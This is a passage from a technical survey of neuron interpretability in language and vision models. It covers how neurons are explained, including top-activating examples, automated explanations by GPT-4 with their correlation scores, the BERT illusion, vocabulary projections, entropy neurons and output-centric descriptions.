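Here η is a small step size. The method needs the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, which a computer can calculate for a network but a neuroscientist can't measure in a cell. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) credits the technique with the first compelling evidence of polysemanticity, because the images often mixed unrelated objects and textures.

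Text is harder to synthesise because one word can't be changed gradually into another. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) cite a 2018 experiment in which synthetic text activated units more strongly than the best passages in a corpus, but they thought language models still lacked a tool comparable to feature visualisation.

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, matches a unit against concepts that people have already marked in images, pixel by pixel. If A is the set of pixels where the unit is strongly active and C is the set of pixels that show the concept, the match is

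IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

For example, if the unit is active on 100 pixels, the concept covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The unit is named after the concept with the best score, so it gets only one name, which has to be in the annotators' list.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes successors that allow for several concepts. Compositional Explanations searches for logical formulas such as "cat OR dog", while Linear Explanations fits weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". A weighted sum suits a unit with linear mixed selectivity. But it has no product term, so of the two, only a logical formula can describe a unit like the one in the film-review example, whose response to negation depends on the adjective.

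Finally, a language model can interpret the passages that activate a unit. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, showed GPT-4 passages that activated a unit of the older model GPT-2 XL, with the activation at each token, and asked it for a short explanation of the unit. They then gave the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicted the unit's activation at each token of some passages without seeing the true values.

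### Scoring a description

The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a across the tokens of the test passages:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the means. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions account for once rescaled, so a score of 0.8 means 64 percent and a score of 0.15 means about 2 percent.

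Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score. According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), it measures how much the model's next-token predictions change when the unit's activations are replaced with the simulated ones. The score took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

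The score depends on the choice of test passages. Most units are inactive on most tokens, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore included the passages that activated each unit most strongly, and added random passages to catch explanations that are too broad.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give an example of how this can fail. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would expose the error. If a share p of all passages contains "2001" and the test uses five random ones, the chance that at least one of them does is

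1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, that chance is about 0.5 percent, and the explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score.

### Do scores fall with depth?

Bills and colleagues produced explanations for all 307,200 MLP units in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI says in its summary that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 explanations, or roughly one in 180, that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI found most of the units with such scores "not very interesting".

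Explanation scores fell with depth, as Atkinson and Feucht report. They also fell sharply when the model under study was larger, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain", according to OpenAI. OpenAI is right to be cautious, because a low score may mean either that a unit has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did at the time, and better explainer models got better scores.

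Foote and colleagues studied depth with a method that doesn't rely on anyone putting a pattern into words. They took the 20 passages that most activated each unit in a six-layer language model and used half of them to build a graph of the token sequences that make the unit fire. Their program first cut each passage down to the shortest stretch, ending at the most activating token, that kept at least half the activation. It then blanked out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which mattered. Another model suggested substitutes for the important tokens, and the program kept any variant that still activated the unit strongly. Because each test changes one token and holds the others fixed, this method is much closer to a tuning experiment than reading top examples.

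They then used each graph to predict where the unit would fire in the other ten passages, counting an activation above half the unit's maximum as firing. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives averages over the units in each layer, along with the F1 of a lookup table that ignores context.

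| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 (last) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Precision falls much further than recall in later layers. In the last layer, the graphs still find about two thirds of the real firings, but more than 60 percent of the firings they predict don't happen. The graphs seem to capture the tokens a late unit fires on better than the context that determines whether it fires.

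One unit in layer 4 activates only when the phrase "category: reptiles" is followed, at a variable distance, by the token "idae", as in the scientific names of animal families. Another responds to unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a sequence that has already appeared in the text. No list of tokens could capture that second unit, but a sentence can describe it, so a poor graph doesn't mean that a unit is inexplicable. Foote and colleagues also suggest that ten passages may be too few to cover what a late unit does.

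However, they chose a model whose activation function discourages many units in a layer from being active at once, which makes mixed units rarer. They expected worse results from ordinary models. Even in this model, one unit responded to a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase with no apparent connection.

The simple pattern of decline did not hold in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 of its MLP units, with several changes to the earlier procedure. They marked the strongly activating tokens in the text instead of listing a number beside every token, a format the explainer model had processed poorly. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each list of top examples and kept the highest-scoring one. To make scoring so many candidates practical, they trained a small model as the simulator. They also trained the explainer on descriptions that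 had scored well.

The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 but rose again after that. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores had two peaks, one for units with good descriptions and one for units with bad ones, which an average doesn't show. A unit's score can also depend heavily on how many descriptions are tried. With only one attempt, one unit in the last layer would probably have looked inexplicable. Four of its five candidate descriptions, which mentioned such things as technical terms and stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which described the unit as responding to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

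For 100 randomly chosen units, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. The 0.61 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.151, because the model, the texts and the simulator had all changed, and Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on descriptions much like those it was scoring. When they used a larger model without that training as the simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher than the human ones (0.38 against 0.34), but both scores fell, so the score clearly depends on the simulator as well as on the unit.

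### Context that lies further back

Scores don't reveal which part of a text makes a unit fire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, measured this in the same Llama model, as part of a system for describing groups of units. They picked 128 units at random from each layer and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to its first 128 tokens, for the 20 examples that most activated each unit in either direction. For each example they estimated how much every token contributed to the activation a:

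attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's input vector for token i. The preceding 8 tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, they were increasingly insufficient to explain it.

This is a problem when reading top examples, because the highlighting shows where a unit fired but not which earlier words made it fire. Foote and colleagues had seen the same trend in their much smaller model by deleting words instead of calculating derivatives. As they removed context, a late unit's activation faded gradually on average, whereas early units needed only a short stretch of text.

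The attribution formula is a linear approximation around one particular text, so its result can differ from the actual effect of removing a word. A unit that depends on distant words can still have a simple description. For example, a unit that responds to any sentence in a legal contract would depend on words far back in the text. This may be why the scores in the Llama model could rise after layer 11 while the units depended on more distant words. The simulator can use the whole passage, but Choi and colleagues used passages with only 65 tokens of web text. If the decisive word came before the passage, neither the explainer nor the simulator received it.

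### Mixed responses in a vision network

Gupta and Kumar tested more directly whether deeper units respond to several things. They compared the last two stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier whose units are channels (filters that the network applies at every position in the image). For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They converted these to vectors with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and grouped the vectors into two to five clusters.

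Their polysemanticity index is a product of three scores:

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Ŝ measures how well separated the clusters are, Q̂ measures how closely they match the dataset's class labels, and D̂ measures how clearly each cluster fits one text label better than any other. Gupta and Kumar compared each raw score with scores from randomised data and rescaled it so that 0.5 means chance and values near 1 mean strong evidence. A channel gets a high index only if all three scores are high.

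The index was higher in the last stage, where the median channel scored above three quarters of the channels in the previous stage. In one high-scoring channel, about half of the top patches showed columns and other vertical structures, and the rest showed foliage and textured backgrounds. A low-scoring channel responded consistently to dog faces.

This result is uncertain, partly because the ranking of channels depends on arbitrary choices. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the old one at only about 0.42, and caption scores from a different text encoder correlated with the originals at about 0.21. The index may also be biased towards the last stage for a reason unrelated to mixing. Channels there sit just before the class scores, so their clusters are likely to match class labels, which raises the index.

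The randomisation behind Ŝ is also puzzling, because Gupta and Kumar describe it as a random rotation of all the patch vectors. A rotation preserves every distance between the vectors, so it should also preserve the separation of the clusters, and it can't show what separation to expect by chance.

A causal test on ten high-scoring channels replaced the most activating patch in an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, which supports the idea that the clusters reflect something the channel detects. But a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it, which is odd if the channel responds strongly to both clusters. The patch's surroundings may matter, in which case a list of two triggers leaves out part of what activates the channel.

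### What top examples leave out

Top examples show only a unit's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not cover lower activations. They found that units that contributed strongly to a behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes had activations outside the range of the top examples. They also found "bible" units that were active on texts with no biblical content. A description based on top examples can therefore be accurate for the strongest activations but do little to explain why a unit is active on a particular text.

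Asking people whether a description fits the top examples doesn't fix this. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such a test ignores both weaker activations and inputs that match the description but don't activate the unit. They prefer to calculate the correlation between a unit's activation and the concept's presence across all images in a dataset.

Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that properly checking one description of one unit would cost about $600 in raters' fees. Raters in their study also made mistakes about 13 percent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a rater with that error rate will wrongly report a lizard in about 130 of the others. The researchers reduced both problems by choosing images that were likely to be informative and by combining several ratings with Bayes' rule. This cut the estimated cost of their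 whole study from $108,000 to $720.

Linear Explanations did best overall in a comparison of explanation methods on two vision models, beating newer methods in which a language model writes a fluent description of the top examples. So at least in vision, a weighted list of concepts can describe a unit's whole range of activation better than a well-written sentence about its strongest activations.

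### The BERT illusion

The apparent meaning of a unit can also change with the texts used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, they began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

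Neuron 221 was not unusual in showing several patterns, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets with 624,712 sentences in total. They also showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82 percent of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a natural thing to interpret.

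Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, and each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space. The ten sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any given direction are therefore likely to be near one another and so to share a theme. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction are different and share a different theme.

Unlike the units discussed so far, the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues used are the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's final layer produces at a special marker at the start of each sentence. These numbers are coordinates of the stream that MLP units read from and add to. No nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so it is not very surprising that they are no more meaningful than random directions. An MLP unit might do better in the same test because it has its own threshold.

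*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial defence for some MLP units. It studied units that promote a particular next token, which may behave more consistently across contexts, and drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many different datasets. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Choi and colleagues likewise combined web pages with chat conversations. A broad collection helps, but ranking examples by peak activation can still hide a second pattern if the first produces slightly higher values.

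### High scores and wrong descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether high-scoring explanations were accurate, using 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 percent. For each one, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit the explanation, put these into sentences and recorded whether the unit activated. They also searched a corpus for text that activated the unit and checked whether that text fit the explanation.

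The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. One unit, explained as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among the 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the original scores were between 0.8 and 1, but the score evidently couldn't be used to identify the most accurate explanations in this group.

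The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, so a unit that responded strongly to days of the week and very slightly to many other things would get low recall. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the weak activations affect the model's output.

Vague wording was another difficulty, because it makes an explanation harder to prove wrong. More than 30 percent of all the explanations from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It isn't clear whether that includes pasta or mozzarella.

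The causal test went worse. Huang and colleagues used tasks the model could do perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They then replaced the activations of selected units with the values those units have when the text says 2000. If the units carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. Units that GPT-4's explanations linked to the relevant concept did about as well as randomly selected units, or somewhat better when the explanations were about numbers. Selecting units by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either method. Changing a single unit did not alter the model's behaviour as predicted in any task.

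This last test goes beyond what Bills and colleagues claimed, since their explanations described what activates a unit, not its effects. Also, if many units accurately track the year, changing only one of them would achieve little. But anyone who wants to edit or monitor a model needs to know which units matter, and on this test the explanations identified them hardly better than chance.

### Twenty factors

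Even a perfect explainer would face the same growth in combinations that limits tuning curves. Suppose a unit might depend on 20 yes/no properties of a text, such as whether the text contains a negation or is in the past tense. An investigator who starts from a baseline text and changes one property at a time needs 21 tests, one for the baseline and one for each property. Changing every pair of properties together takes another 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 tests. Testing all combinations takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576 tests.

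The first 211 tests are enough if the response contains no interaction among three or more properties. Otherwise they can be badly misleading. For example, a unit that fires only when three particular properties are all present would be silent in all 211 tests, at least if the baseline text has none of the 20 properties. The investigator would conclude that it responds to nothing on the list. Testing every group of three would reveal the response, but would require 1,140 more tests.

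A million tests are feasible in a network, though they would be hopeless in an animal. A computer that processes 1,000 short texts a second would finish them in under 18 minutes. But with 40 properties instead of 20, the same computer would need about 35 years. Someone also has to write the texts, and many properties can't vary independently (a text can hardly be entirely in French and full of English idioms). And if the unit's response depended on all 20 properties in an irregular way, the result would be a table with a million rows, which wouldn't explain the response.

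The best reply is that real units are probably not so irregular, and that a search can find the combinations that matter without trying all of them. If a unit fires only for a combination of three properties, and the corpus contains texts with all three, those texts will top the list of texts that activate it most. The investigator can then change one word at a time in those texts to find out which properties are necessary. Foote and colleagues did this automatically, and MAIA does something similar for images. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA as a language model that looks at a unit's top images, generates or edits others, and uses the results to choose its next experiment. For artificial units whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier method that only looks at top images, and slightly preferred them to descriptions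 by people with the same tools.

Better explainers have also raised scores. OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to its explanations and revised them. Choi and colleagues found that the best candidate's score kept rising as they sampled more descriptions, though with quickly diminishing returns. Their fitted curves level off at a maximum score, which was higher after they trained the explainer on good descriptions. So some of the low scores of 2023 came from weak explainers rather than from the units, and nobody knows how much higher the maximum can go.

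A higher score on top examples still leaves the rest of a unit's activity untested and doesn't show what the activity is for. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that activates on full stops. The unit might make the model more likely to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Its activations could be the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to look at how the unit affects the rest of the network.

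## How well does correlation with outputs explain them?

One could study the full-stop unit the way neuroscientists studied motor neurons, by checking which tokens the model tends to predict when the unit is active. Finding that these tokens usually start with a capital letter would not show that the unit causes the capitals. Capitals follow full stops anyway, so the correlation would exist even if the unit did nothing. In a network, the investigator can instead calculate at least part of the unit's influence from its output weights.

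### Correlation, direct effect and total effect

Three measures relate a unit's activation to the logit of a possible next token. The correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together across many texts. The direct effect is what the unit adds to the logit through its own output weights. The total effect is how much the logit changes when someone changes the unit's activation and recomputes every later layer.

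The direct effect on token t is a product:

direct effect = a · (w · uₜ)

Here, a is the unit's activation, w is its vector of output weights, and uₜ is the vector for token t in the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits.

This leaves out a step. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation s. (It also applies a learned scaling, which one can fold into uₜ.) With w centred in the same way, the direct effect becomes

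direct effect = a · (w · uₜ) / s

The same activation therefore changes the logits less when the stream is large. But s depends on everything in the stream, including what this unit adds, so a unit can also change all the logits by changing s. Researchers who calculate direct effects usually hold s at its original value, so their results leave out this effect.

A unit's activation can correlate perfectly with a token's logit even when the unit makes that token less likely. For example, an invented unit might have an activation of 2 right after the word "New" and 0 everywhere else. Its product w · uₜ for "York" is −1, so after "New" it subtracts 2 from the logit of "York", while other parts of the network add 6. Ignoring normalisation, the logit is then 4 after "New" and, we can assume, 0 elsewhere. The word "New" raises both the activation and the logit, so their correlation is 1.

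Now suppose the unit also switches on a later unit, which adds 5 to the logit of "York". The direct effect is still −2, but the total effect is −2 + 5 = 3. Someone who looked only at the unit's output weights would wrongly conclude that it suppresses "York" overall.

Fetz and Cheney's spike-triggered averages in motor cortex came close to measuring a direct effect, because a delay of a few milliseconds leaves little time for a signal to travel by other routes.

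### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

Calculating w · uₜ for every token in the vocabulary and sorting the results shows which tokens a unit promotes or suppresses most. This vocabulary projection takes one matrix multiplication and needs no text, so the choice of dataset can't mislead researchers as it did in the BERT experiment.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated the output of each MLP block as an update to the model's current prediction of the next token. They split the update into contributions from single units and found that each promotes concepts that people can often recognise. They used this finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

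In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a large family of late-layer neurons with a clear role in predicting the next token. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers, and suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set. One suppression neuron lowers the probability of the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons typically sit in later layers than prediction neurons.

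To find such neurons without reading thousands of lists, researchers use kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution is dominated by a few extreme values:

K = (1/V) Σ ((zₜ − μ)/σ)⁴

Here zₜ is the projection onto token t, V is the number of tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A unit that adds the same amount to 50 tokens out of 50,000 and nothing to the rest has a kurtosis of about 1,000, even if 25 of those tokens are names of dogs and the other 25 are names of tools. High kurtosis shows that a unit strongly affects only a few tokens, but someone still has to check whether those tokens are related.

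Neurons with clear roles are easy to overcount because people remember them. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights, and looked for neurons that activated on the same inputs in all of them. These "universal" neurons usually had clear interpretations, but they made up only 1 to 5 percent of the total. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. This suggests that the neurons that are easiest to explain are not typical, although it isn't a count of prediction and suppression neurons, which the researchers identified from weights.

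### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of neurons in the last MLP block that have a substantial indirect effect, even though they have no later layer to act through. They called these entropy neurons because changing their activation changes the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few.

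In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how confidence regulation neurons operate. They looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons that had large output weights but changed all the logits by nearly the same amount. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons seemed to do almost nothing. But training penalises large weights, and it would have shrunk these weights if the neurons were useless.

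The explanation starts with the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 Small turns a stream of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in the stream that have almost no direct effect on any logit. This is surprising because a matrix that expands its input so much would be expected to use all 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.

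Entropy neurons still affect the logits, because their output lengthens the residual stream and LayerNorm then divides the whole stream by a larger number. Suppose the centred stream has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 at right angles to it, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20, so LayerNorm divides by twice as much as before. This halves the part of the stream that determines the logits, which halves the logits too.

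| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Logits with the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The first token is the most likely in both cases, but its probability is much lower in the second. The jump is exaggerated to keep the numbers round.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by replacing a neuron's activation a with its average ā, which turns the final stream x into

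x′ = x + (ā − a) · w

They measured how much this changed the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the actual next token. Then they repeated the measurement but made LayerNorm divide x′ by the standard deviation of the original x. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but they differed a lot for six entropy neurons. In some cases, fixing the divisor left only a small fraction of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in other model families, including a distinct group in LLaMA2 7B.

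One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, also shows why correlation is a poor guide. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small detects the repetition and becomes very confident about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues gave it sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, entropy fell and the neuron became more active. Holding the neuron's activation down to its average from the first half reduced entropy by up to a further 70 percent, so the neuron had been making the model less confident, the opposite of what the correlation suggests. It seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing a large loss when the model is confidently wrong.

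Even the sign of the output weights can be misleading. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. One such neuron in the model Pythia 410M has output weights that promote rare tokens and suppress common ones, yet it moves the prediction towards the overall frequencies. This is because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies.

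### Describing neurons by their effects

In the examples so far, people read the list of promoted tokens themselves. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, automated this and compared it with descriptions based on top examples. They gave a language model one of three kinds of evidence about a unit and asked for a description:

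- the texts that activate the unit most
- the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection
- the tokens whose logits change most, on average over 32 random snippets of text, when the unit's activation is held at a high value.

The last one estimates the total effect, since all the later layers run with the changed activation. They also tried combinations.

For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the sentences that fit. A description with no relation to the unit should pass about half the time. The table gives the share of descriptions that passed for 2,560 MLP neurons from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a margin of error of one or two percentage points.

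| Evidence behind the description | Passed the input test (%) |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 85.6 |
| Top examples, with the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions | 89.8 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 |
| Measured token changes | 74.0 |
| Top examples and vocabulary projection | 86.7 |
| Top examples and token changes | 87.2 |
| All three | 86.2 |

The second row uses the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, who selected them for how well they predict activations. It is perhaps surprising that the vocabulary projection did as well as it did, since it contains no information about when the unit fires. Many units evidently respond to the same sort of words they promote.

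For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues held the unit at several high values while the model continued openings such as "I think". A language model judge was given the resulting texts, along with texts produced by amplifying two random units, and had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. On this test, descriptions based on effects generally did better than those based on top examples, and combinations did best.

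But no method did very well on this test for anything inside an MLP block, where the best scores were 45 to 50 percent, compared with about 66 percent for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks make gradual changes to the stream and are harder to steer. The test is lenient in that a vague description could be enough to tell a unit's texts from those of two random units. But it also holds the unit at a high value at every token, which never happens in normal use, so a correct description of the unit's ordinary role might fail.

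A combined description beats either kind alone at predicting effects, but not at predicting when a Llama neuron fires. On that test, adding output evidence raised the score by about a point at most, and the best descriptions from top examples alone still scored highest. The argument for combining them is that a user often needs to know both what activates a unit and what it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest by itself.

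Few studies so far test how units or features affect the output. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists ten studies that score descriptions by simulating activations and only three that change a unit or feature and look at the output.

### Separating what one neuron writes

Polysemantic neurons are also hard to interpret by vocabulary projection. If a neuron's output weights combine several sets of tokens, the top-ranked tokens are a mix of those sets or come only from the strongest one. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to decompose such a weight vector without running the model on any text.

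Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector v of the same length as the neuron's weight vector w, close to it in direction, but with a higher kurtosis. It minimises

−λ · log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

K(v) is the kurtosis of v's vocabulary projection, cos(v, w) is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and λ sets the weight on kurtosis. The method then hides the tokens that stand out in v and searches again, 50 times in all, so each search has to find something new. The results are called vocabulary channels.

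The neurons in these models are gated, so each has two vectors of input weights and one of output weights. Avrahamy and colleagues applied the method to both the input and output weights of 100 neurons per layer, in layers 18 and 22 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and layers 4 and 18 of the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The two Llama layers are deeper middle layers, not the last ones.

On the input side, a language model described each channel and wrote texts that fit the description. In Llama, these texts activated the neuron more than other texts did for 71 percent of the channels in layer 18 and 58 percent in layer 22. Components from sparse autoencoders, the strongest alternative tested, reached 49 and 46 percent, and random channels 25 and 20 percent. In Gemma, the method scored 46 and 47 percent. A judge given five descriptions matched a top passage to the right channel 55 percent of the time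 in layer 18 of Llama and 49 percent in layer 22, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The method improves on giving each neuron one label, but for about half of the strongest activations the judge still couldn't tell which channel was responsible.

On the output side, the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output weights, inserted the altered vector into a prompt designed to make the model name what the vector contains, and counted the words it produced. Words belonging to the removed channel appeared 87 to 90 percent less often, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more common on average. This is good evidence that the channels can be separated within the vector, but weaker evidence about what the neuron does, because the test uses the vector by itself and doesn't measure how removing a channel changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

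Avrahamy and colleagues also merged the channel descriptions into one description per neuron. For 150 Llama neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22, they compared the merged descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues and with descriptions based on both top examples and vocabulary projections. The judge preferred the merged descriptions to those of Choi and colleagues 63 to 69 percent of the time on passages that ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. The descriptions based on top examples and vocabulary projections were nearly as good as the merged ones on the strongest activations but worse on moderate ones, a weakness of top examples that starting from the weights avoids.

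The descriptions in these comparisons came from the neurons' input weights, and the judge only compared how well they explained an activation. Nobody tested whether the descriptions predict the neuron's effect on the output, so the comparisons don't show that output evidence improves a description.

The method also assumes that high kurtosis marks a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues support this with neurons that earlier researchers had identified as carrying one concept. The median of these neurons had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95 percent in another. But this shows only that neurons with one concept tend to have high kurtosis. A channel with high kurtosis could still carry two concepts, such as dogs and tools.

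### Units that act through other units

A neuron halfway up Llama 3.1 8B has 229,376 MLP neurons above it, and any of them may respond to what it writes. A vocabulary projection leaves out all of these responses. This may be why, in experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, descriptions based on such projections predicted effects badly in early layers and improved with depth. Units far from the output can matter as much as those near it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that silencing universal neurons in early layers particularly damaged the model's predictions. Most of that damage presumably passed through later layers.

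Measuring how token predictions change when a unit is held at a high value includes the effects of later layers, but averaging over random texts can hide the result. For example, a unit that tracks whether a bracket is open might strongly promote a closing bracket at the end of a phrase and do nothing elsewhere, and most positions in a random snippet aren't the end of a bracketed phrase. If a unit promotes a token in one context and suppresses it in another, the average effect could even be zero.

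The alternative is to trace the effect in one text at a time. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do this for the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP block using a large number of features that are rarely active. They calculate a feature's contribution to the logit of token t as

contribution = a · (d · J · uₜ)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is the direction it writes to the stream, and J describes how a small change at that point affects the end of the stream in this text. Without J, the expression would be the direct effect.

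One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs. Its main effect is to make the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", but a description of its inputs would make it look like a feature for prepositions or grammar. Some of the phrases take several tokens to complete, so a list of promoted next tokens would show only how they begin.

However, Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat attention patterns, activation functions and normalisation as fixed when they calculate J. The calculation therefore can't include the effect of a later unit that switches on because of the change, like the one that promoted "York" in the earlier example. It would also leave out the effect of an entropy neuron, which comes entirely from changing the normalisation.

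Golimblevskaia and colleagues also described features from weights alone, keeping only the input tokens that activated the feature when they ran the model. This worked for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the share was lowest in the middle layers and partly recovered towards the output. The features it failed on also tended to have poor descriptions from top-activating examples, so combining the two methods helps less than one might hope. Descriptions from every method scored low on predicting a feature's effect on the output, although scores rose in later layers. The researchers attribute the low scores to redundancy, since changing one feature rarely has much effect when others do similar work.

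A neuron's weights can reveal an indirect role if the investigator compares them with the right component. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely neurons' output weights align with what attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) read, and found neurons that control how much a head attends to the first token of the text. A head that attends mostly to the first token adds little to the residual stream, so these neurons in effect switch the head on or off.

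A list of tokens could not describe such a neuron, even combined with a list of triggers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their output-side methods can describe only what the vocabulary can express. "Makes this head inactive" and "reduces confidence" are short, accurate descriptions of what a neuron does, but researchers found them by looking for a particular mechanism. To describe a unit that helps count sentences, researchers would have to guess that something later in the network uses the count, and then find it.

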